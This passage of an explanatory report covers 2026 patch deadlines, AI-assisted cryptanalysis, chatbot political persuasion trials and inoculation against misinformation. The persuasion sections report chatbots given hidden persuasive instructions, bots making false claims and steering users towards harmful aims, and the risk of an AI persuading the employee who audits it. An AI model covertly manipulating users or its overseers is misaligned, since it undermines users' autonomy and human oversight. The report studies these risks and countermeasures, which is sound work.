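| Flaw | First known attacks | Patch available | Federal deadline | Attackers' lead over the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco network equipment | 2023 | 25 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | More than two years |
| PHP | 17 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 12 days |

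An emergency order from CISA gave agencies only two days to secure their Cisco systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). But Expert Insights' *CISA Orders Emergency Patching of Actively Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day* (2026) reports that since 2023 attackers had been using the flaw, which let them take over equipment without a password.

The PHP case is less clear. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to four days before the patches. Many early attempts failed, and two security companies retracted claims that attacks had succeeded. Experts had found working attack methods by 25 October, and *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported successful attacks two days later. An agency that waited until the deadline would have been exposed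 to a working attack for about four days.

The new directive responds to this by including some dangerous flaws in its second three-day category before anyone has used them. It also requires agencies to check whether an attacker is already inside when a flaw is among the worst listed. In its guidance, CISA tells them to save the contents of a computer's memory before patching, since a restart can destroy traces of the intruder. The PHP patch takes effect only after the web server restarts, so a team that rushed to install it could have destroyed evidence of a break-in.

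A more basic problem for most organisations is that old flaws pile up. Detectify, a company that tests its customers' websites by sending harmless attacks, looked at 1,293 customers in the US, the UK and the Nordic countries. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that 86% of the serious flaws still open among US customers were more than 90 days old, compared with 92% in the UK and 97% in the Nordic countries.

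These percentages may make the problem look worse than it is. Suppose a team finds 100 serious flaws a month, fixes 90 of them within ten days and never fixes the other ten. After five years it will have about 630 open flaws, 600 it has ignored and 30 it is working on. About 90% of them will be more than 90 days old, even though the team fixes nine out of ten flaws promptly. Some of the ignored flaws may also be on machines that hardly matter.

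Detectify's other measure avoids this problem because it tracks flaws from the day they were found. Public bodies fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, the lowest share of the five sectors measured, while consumer brands fixed 46.2%. Detectify's chief executive blames old equipment, slow purchasing and divided ownership. A security team may know what to change on a machine that belongs to another department. A three-day deadline does little about any of these causes unless the team also gets authority over the machine.

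### Costs, small firms and secret flaws

Agencies may be unable to meet short deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would be frequent and that he doubted whether more than a hundred agencies could keep up. He seems to have been right about the frequency, since seven of the 13 listed flaws due to be fixed between 30 November and 17 December had three-day deadlines. Installing updates quickly can also cause new problems. Microsoft's September updates broke some remote connections, and its October update disabled a security feature on some computers, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

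CISA replies that the directive removes more work than it adds. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 50,000 outstanding flaws would have 500 urgent ones and could put off more than 30,000. That seems worthwhile, especially now that AI finds so many flaws. Microsoft alone fixed a record 1,407 in October, and attackers were known to be using only one. Three-day deadlines can be frequent for flaws on CISA's list and still apply to only 1% of an agency's flaws, because the list covers a tiny, dangerous minority. But one agency is a small sample, and 500 urgent repairs would still be hard work for a short-staffed team.

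Small manufacturers may not know that the European duties exist. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. A firm with five employees can't easily have somebody ready on a Sunday to file a report within 24 hours. The Act makes some allowance for this. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour warning, and open-source organisations can't be fined at all. Small firms still have to fix their products, which seems fair, because a flaw in a cheap camera is as useful to an attacker as one in an expensive camera.

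The hardest objection to answer is that reports of unpatched flaws, which manufacturers must now send to governments, could be misused. Dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that intelligence agencies could use the reports for spying, and that a hacker who got into the collection could use the flaws in attacks. Supporters can reply that the duty applies only to flaws somebody is already exploiting, so they are no longer completely secret. The European Commission also points out that a national team can delay passing a report to other countries on security grounds.

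That reply has become weaker, because an AI model may need only a short description of a flaw to find it, and a hundred criminal groups using a flaw do more damage than one group using it quietly. The first warning should therefore name the product and the urgency but leave out technical details until a patch exists. Governments could also promise not to use reported flaws for spying, although outsiders would find it hard to check whether they kept that promise.

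### When the method itself is weak

Patches work because most flaws, like the one in wolfSSL, are mistakes in a particular program. If the encryption method itself is weak, a program can follow it perfectly and still be insecure. Every program that uses the method then has to switch to a different method, and two computers can't communicate securely until both have switched. Some devices have the old method built into their chips, so their owners have to replace the devices.

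Replacement can also come too late for information already sent. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once the method fails. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the condition for being safe as

years the data must stay secret + years the replacement takes < years until somebody can break the method

If a hospital needs 9 years to replace its encryption and its records must stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to stay secure for 29 years, a problem that a directive with a three-day deadline cannot solve.

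Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, would break RSA and the other methods that protect most internet connections, so governments have begun planning to replace these methods. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. An EU roadmap of June 2025 asks member states to start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. In the United States, a 2024 draft from the national standards institute would disallow the vulnerable methods after 2035.

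Those dates were based on expectations about quantum computers. In July 2026 AI became a second threat to the plan. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using Claude Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither result affected systems in use.

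Anybody can check the HAWK attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to check, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it does.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is choosing new cryptographic methods anyway, and rejecting a weak one now is far easier than replacing it later in billions of devices. HAWK is a good example. Green acknowledges that AI might undermine all the candidates, which limits the argument.

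By December the concern had moved to unpublished results. The New York Times reported that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects US national security systems, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A small team in close contact with the agency would do any further work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the request came before rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA, and that the standard form of RSA had not been broken. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

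The two companies had issued a joint statement on 5 December but announced no pause. They said they had told the government about the weaknesses, which posed no immediate threat to the public, and had limited who could see the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks.

There is a reasonable case for a pause. If a company finds a way to break a cryptographic method that everyone uses, and the finding leaks, nobody can issue a patch, so every month of secrecy gives people more time to switch. The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants careful disclosure, but thinks no one can count on discoveries staying within one country or a few companies.

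The timelines support Goldwasser. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Official plans for replacing current cryptography run to 2035. Even if the lag in cryptography were three times as long, a pause by two American companies would cover only a small part of the nine years until then. It would also stop those companies from testing the new cryptographic methods before everybody adopts them.

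Research on candidate methods such as HAWK should therefore continue openly. But when an attack works against a method already in use, the companies have good reason to restrict the details while they warn the people who must replace it, many of whom are outside the United States. If only the NSA receives the warnings, it has to choose between helping everyone change methods and keeping a weakness it could use to read foreign messages.

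## Political persuasion by chatbots

AI can also do harm by persuading people to change their votes. A campaign, a foreign government or a chatbot company could hold millions of private conversations at once and argue for the same side in all of them. Researchers have measured fairly well how one such conversation affects a willing participant, but they know much less about how many voters would ever have one.

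### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trials. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The trials covered 707 issues and 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

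People's opinions moved 8.3 points further than the control group's when models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points further when models were told to use plenty of facts and evidence. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. With it, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Making false claims doesn't seem to be what makes a model persuasive, since a model that the researchers told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and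 falsehoods, can sway voters* that accuracy falls because a bot that needs a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same month, tested chatbot persuasion before real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a bot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. People who had opposed the bot's candidate moved up to about four points out of 100 towards that candidate. The effect was weaker a month later but still detectable. In Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 elections, opponents moved by about ten points. The effect was smaller in the United States, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

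According to Science News, the American conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote. In all three countries, the bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, although the researchers had told every bot to stick to facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with that of skilled people. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

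| Persuader | Opinion change compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

Among people who began by opposing the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI was also better at raising donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

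Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of claims they heard that were false.

### From a trial to an election

Trials like these probably overstate the effect on an election. Participants are paid to sit through an argument, usually hear only one side, and give their opinion minutes later. Outside a trial, voters can close the window and will hear from the other campaign before election day. But trials could also understate the effect, because participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot only once. Someone who has used a chatbot for years may trust it, and it can return to a subject repeatedly.

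Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested these possibilities in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

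The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, a shift too small to distinguish from zero.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the bot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Passing remarks are also weakly persuasive. Users whose habits gave the bot more openings saw over twice as many arguments, but their views shifted no more than other users' did. Even this restrained version was commercially damaging, since users rated it as slightly more biased and were less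 willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence about ordinary use, but it comes from one fairly obscure policy and one cautious set of instructions. Without any such instructions, there may be no effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models steered to persuade moved voters by 3.5 points, while the same models conversing naturally had no detectable effect.

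The effect on an election depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation as well as on what it does to them:

votes switched = voters × share who use chatbots × share of those who discuss the election with one × share of those who switch × share of the switches that last

The values below describe an invented election in which every chatbot favours the same candidate.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
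|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Use chatbots | 50% | Survey of American adults |
| Discuss the election with one | 10% | Assumed, from usage data |
| Switch to the favoured candidate | 2% | Assumed |
| Switches that last until election day | 40% | Assumed, from the one-month follow-up in Britain |

The survey figure comes from *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The 10% is based on an Anthropic figure, cited by Velez and colleagues, that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. If every conversation has that chance of being about the election, someone who has 20 conversations during the campaign has about a 10% chance of having at least one about it. This estimate is generous, because users asked for a voting recommendation in only 0.01% of conversations, and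 many of the other election conversations were presumably about practical matters such as where to vote.

The result is 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 400 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 800 votes, or 0.08 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close race.

The estimated effect is much larger under different assumptions. If half of chatbot users discussed the election, the margin would change by 0.4 points. If the vote were on an obscure ballot measure and 20% of those users switched, close to the result of the open conversation about basic income, the margin would change by 4 points. The danger is therefore greater in referendums, primaries and local races, where people start with weak opinions, and it will grow if more people take political questions to chatbots. But a company whose chatbot argued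 so openly with millions of users would have trouble keeping it secret.

Campaigns can use chatbots to start political conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. This lets chatbots reach more people, but people can ignore a text far more easily than a survey they are being paid to finish. Figures on how many voters reply and keep replying are missing, and campaigns are in the best position to collect them.

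### Labels and warnings

The simplest countermeasure is to label AI-written messages as such. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a change of much more than two points either way. Most people believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

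Labels also did not make a chatbot less persuasive in live conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label.

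A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign. Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do seems to matter much more than telling them that it is a chatbot.

A warning can reduce political persuasion by chatbots without revealing any particular bot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two trials with 3,208 Americans in total. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. This cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37%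 to 59%. Also telling participants which side the bot would take made no significant difference. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by only about 1.8 points in one trial and 3.2 in the other, because the bots had not changed opinions much without it.

Warnings remove only about half of a chatbot's persuasive effect, and half of a strong AI's effect is roughly equal to that of a professional canvasser. Warnings may also make people less receptive to good arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject, under instructions to be truthful. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its effect by 28%. The share who abandoned the mistaken belief altogether fell from 34% to 22%.

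That message accused the chatbot of political bias, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning was neutral and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. Still, a trial would need to test the warning on both accurate and misleading bots to show whether it makes people more discerning. Its effect may also fade as people see it repeatedly, as often happens with security warnings.

Someone also has to show the warning. A campaign that wants to deceive voters won't show one voluntarily, and a company that secretly steers its own chatbot controls the screen where it would appear. This is a reason to teach the general point in advance, through schools or public campaigns.

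### A second AI, or the other side of the argument

A separate AI could watch the conversation and warn the user when something looks manipulative. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested this with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The conversations contained planted tricks, such as flattery and favouritism towards certain brands. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7% when they were warned at the moment of each trick. Three other versions, including two that briefed people beforehand, had no significant effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the trial needs repeating, and it did not cover politics.

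*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a study of 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim. For example, the chatbot might nudge somebody who asked about savings towards risky investments. When the screen marked and explained the manipulative phrases, people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim.

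That figure shows what perfect detection could achieve, because the marks came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would never share. When the researchers tried a separate AI classifier on 100 replies, its judgements barely agreed with those of human reviewers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A product built on that classifier would miss many tricks and flag many innocent sentences. It would probably do even worse on politics, because the most persuasive political bots mostly recite facts and use few emotional tricks that it could detect.

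The traditional remedy for a one-sided argument is to hear the other side, but there seems to be no good trial of this against a persuasive chatbot. A useful trial would take people who had just talked to such a bot, randomly assign some of them to a second bot arguing the opposite case, and ask everyone for their opinion a month later. The two effects might largely cancel out. Or people might come away with twice as many false claims, since both bots would be pushed to supply facts. Conversations in which an AI corrects a false belief are different because the evidence favours one side.

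Even if a second bot worked, voters would have to choose to open it. A chatbot that gave the strongest case for each side whenever someone asked about a policy would avoid this problem, but voters would have to rely on the company's good faith.

### What the law can reach

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It could plausibly cover a bot that gave voters a false election date. A chatbot with secret political instructions is a harder case. The secrecy may well count as deceptive, but a regulator would have to show significant harm from a shift in opinion that few users could notice.

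The Act's transparency duties for chatbots took effect later, on 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. Companies must ensure users know they are dealing with an AI, and organisations that publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must disclose that the material is artificial. The chatbot rule could expose a bot that poses as a human volunteer. But it requires much the same label that made no difference in the trial, so it will do little about a bot that people already know is a bot.

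Another EU law requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, but it does not cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest a similar rule for chatbots, which would require a persuasive bot to disclose its aim and instructions. Their results support this, but the rule would need inspections because a dishonest campaign could publish false instructions.

Outsiders can do some of that inspection without seeing the instructions. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask the same questions repeatedly and watch for answers that turn political. This would work well against a company that steered everyone, but less well against one that steered only undecided voters in a few districts, unless the auditors' test accounts looked like those voters.

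More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Many require a disclaimer, and some go further. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to harm a candidate or influence the result. These laws could deter a local campaign from faking a video of its opponent taking a bribe, but they are hard to enforce against an anonymous account abroad. Broad bans also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, and a federal judge struck down California's in August 2025. The laws mostly don't cover text conversations, because these don't imitate anyone's face or voice.

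None of these laws would stop a chatbot from openly making an accurate but one-sided case. That seems right, because canvassers and newspaper columnists do the same, and a government with the power to forbid it could silence its critics. Rules about disclosure and secret steering are easier to defend, and they target the cases where users are least able to resist.

### The dispute over super-persuasion

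Some researchers worry about super-persuasion, the idea that AI could become far more persuasive than the best human persuaders. AI already has a clear lead in text. In the 2026 trials, the highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, about four points below the AI's average.

Models also become more persuasive with scale and training. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model. Changes late in training could add more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would persuade best. Using it to choose replies raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level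 with the older GPT-4o. Anyone with modest equipment could do the same, and a developer's safeguards would not stop them.

One argument for a ceiling on AI persuasion is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters came from speed and length. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length in 2026, its lead disappeared. That suggests the AI was a fast, well-informed writer with no special power to persuade. Replies are already instant, and people can only read so much, so writing faster or longer may add little.

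Persuasiveness also rises slowly with scale, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, going from 12 points to 24 would take over ten million times the computing. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people feared most, added less than half a point on average in the 2025 trials. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

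Newer models fit this picture so far. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial used a version of GPT-5.6 with the same fact-heavy instructions that had produced a 10.6-point shift in opinion in 2025. The new chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points, on issues chosen because people had proved persuadable on them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the newer one does not subtract a control group's result, but there is no sign of a sudden jump.

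Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results from trials have not carried over to the real world. If every campaign and intelligence agency can get superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible somewhere. This is a fair challenge, but private conversations leave few traces, and an effect of a fraction of a point, like the one in the worked example, would not be noticeable among everything else that moves an election.

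The evidence for a ceiling is reasonably good for short text conversations between strangers about policy, which is what the trials measured. It is much weaker for voice conversations and for AI companions that people confide in every day. It is also weak for an AI that needs to win over one particular person, such as an employee who audits it. An average of 14 points across thousands of people doesn't show how often a model would succeed with one carefully chosen target after months of trying. A company can protect itself against such targeted persuasion by requiring a second person, who has not been talking to the AI, to approve any important decision about the AI.

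## Teaching people to recognise manipulation

The short warning that halved a chatbot's effect on political opinions was shown to people just before the conversation began. People are unlikely to get a warning at the right moment in ordinary life, so psychologists have tried to prepare them in advance. Prebunking, or inoculation, means warning people about a manipulation technique and showing them a weakened example of it before they encounter it.

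The comparison with vaccination dates from the 1960s. A warning that somebody may try to mislead them should make people want to resist, and a weakened example, with an explanation of what is wrong with it, lets them practise resisting. Early versions prepared people for one particular argument. Many newer ones teach people to recognise a technique instead, because the same few tricks appear in false stories on every subject and teachers don't have to predict which rumours will spread.

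Prebunking also avoids two weaknesses of fact-checking. A fact-check reaches only some of the people who saw the false story, and those who accept the correction often remain influenced by what they first read.

### A ninety-second lesson

Psychologists at Cambridge and Bristol made five short animated videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on threats to open societies. The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of the person's argument. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested all five in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022).

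A false dichotomy presents two options as if people had to choose between them, when they could have both or something else. The video about it first warns viewers that they will meet attempts to manipulate them, then explains the technique and why the reasoning fails, and finally shows the technique in funny, fictional examples. None of the five videos uses political examples, because viewers might stop listening if they felt that a video was attacking their side. The video on incoherence borrows from the cartoon series *Family Guy*.

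On YouTube, the false-dichotomy video ran as a skippable advertisement before the user's chosen video. Within a day, some viewers saw a test headline, such as one claiming that we must either improve education or deal with street crime, and had to pick the technique it used from four options. A government can do both, so viewers who remembered the lesson should have recognised a false dichotomy.

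### Results in the laboratory and on YouTube

Nearly 6,500 Americans took part in six online trials. Each person watched either one of the videos or a clip about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative version or a neutral one of similar content and length. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between a person's average ratings of the two kinds of post, and reported the video's effect as

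*d* = (average of the video group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The average viewer does better than about 69% of the comparison group when *d* is 0.5, and about 58% when *d* is 0.2.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging what to trust | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
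| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos worked about equally well across political views, ages and levels of education. A repeat of the emotional-language trial a year later found somewhat larger effects. But every video improved recognition much more than it improved trust or what people said they would share.

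The YouTube campaign tested the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one, and 22,632 people answered a test question, roughly half of whom had not seen a video. Watching one raised correct answers by about 5%. The effect size was 0.09 on a scale similar to *d*, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. Each view cost about five cents. If 100 views produce at most five extra correct answers, the campaign paid at least a dollar for each additional person who could name the technique a day later, which is cheap if being able to name it helps people.

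The field test is also less informative than the laboratory trials because every test headline contained a manipulation technique. People who had just become more inclined to see manipulation everywhere would also have scored better.

### From spotting a trick to resisting it

Emotional language does not reliably show whether a story is true or false. A true report of a hospital scandal, for example, may be full of outrage. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

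People may not use the skill unless somebody asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed where they could like and share posts, and partway through they saw either the emotional-language video or a control video. The emotional-language video had essentially no effect on what people liked or shared when the feed contained real tweets. It also failed to reduce sharing in a feed of invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts (*d* = 0.16) only when the feed consisted entirely of posts written to test emotional manipulation.

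Emotional language in a real tweet isn't necessarily manipulative, so some of those who ignored the lesson may have been right to do so, but that can't explain the failure with the mixed invented posts. The conditions also favoured the lesson, since nobody could skip the video and the posts followed immediately. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, based on a British experiment with 2,430 people that also measured engagement on a simulated platform. Inoculation may therefore change behaviour under some conditions, but recognition scores alone are poor evidence that it has.

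### Discernment and general suspicion

A lesson about manipulation could also make people distrust everything. Suppose someone reads 50 true posts and 50 false ones, and believes 40 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. The table shows two ways a lesson could halve the number of false posts this person believes.

| Invented reader | True posts believed | False posts believed | Correct judgements out of 100 | *d*′ |
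|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 40 | 20 | 70 | 1.09 |
| More suspicious | 30 | 10 | 70 | 1.09 |
| More discerning | 40 | 10 | 80 | 1.68 |

The last column is a measure of discernment from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise:

*d*′ = *z*(share of true posts believed) − *z*(share of false posts believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The theory assumes that each post seems more or less true to the reader, who believes it if it seems true enough to pass a cutoff. Suspicion raises the cutoff for all posts without changing *d*′, whereas discernment increases *d*′ by making true and false posts differ more in how true they seem.

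In a trial that used only false posts, both changes would look equally successful. But the suspicious reader is no better at telling true posts from false ones, and may do worse outside the trial, where most posts are presumably true. In a feed of 950 true posts and 50 false ones, the same change would lead this reader to reject ten more false posts and 190 more true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of two online inoculation games, Bad News and Go Viral!, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. In Bad News, players create and spread mild, humorous misinformation on a simulated social network to learn how it works. Players of the two games became more likely to call any news item false, whether or not it was. Their ability to tell true news from false improved by a *d* of 0.17, compared with 0.09 for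 people who had played Tetris or nothing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that such games could do harm, because rejecting good evidence about vaccines may be worse than believing some rumours.

The difference of 0.08 between the two groups was not statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from about −0.22 to 0.38. The reanalysis does not show a benefit to discernment, but it does not rule out a modest one. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence against Bad News. Four student teams repeated the experiment with 353 undergraduates and included more true posts than the original had. The game lowered belief in false posts by a *d* of 0.58 and in true posts by 0.51.

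In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the game's researchers, acknowledge that the games may affect how people judge real news. They propose exercises with feedback as a remedy, which makes sense because players would learn when they had wrongly rejected a true story.

The main rebuttal is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025). It pools 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and finds that both games and videos improve discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden worked on both the meta-analysis and the original videos, but this overlap is no reason to dismiss the result, which rests on far more data than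 the 2023 reanalysis. The result does depend on the quality of the underlying tests. In the video trials, the neutral posts differed from the manipulative ones mainly in the feature the video had just taught, which makes discernment easier than it would be with ordinary news.

The dispute over Bad News continues. *Re-examining the bad news game* found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones. The case for the videos is better because their trials measured reactions to neutral posts from the start, but those trials tested whether people could recognise manipulation techniques more than whether they could judge what was true.

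### How quickly the lesson fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one, participants who read only a misleading petition, which suggested that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming, lowered their estimate of the scientific consensus from 84% to 80%. Those who first read a text preparing them for the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%. Another experiment used the game Bad News and measured how reliable people thought misleading posts were.

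| Effect of the lesson (*d*) | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and more than 60% in 29. The reminder, a second reading about a week after the first, seems to have helped, but the difference between people who read the text twice and those who read it once was not statistically significant. Maertens and colleagues report that the videos can also work for a month and conclude that reminders can strengthen fading effects.

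Memory explained most of how long the effect lasted. People who remembered more of the lesson resisted better, and the second reading greatly improved what they remembered without making them more motivated to resist. A reminder should therefore repeat the explanation rather than the warning. A campaign that runs once, two months before an election, would probably lose most of its effect by polling day.

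### National campaigns and school lessons

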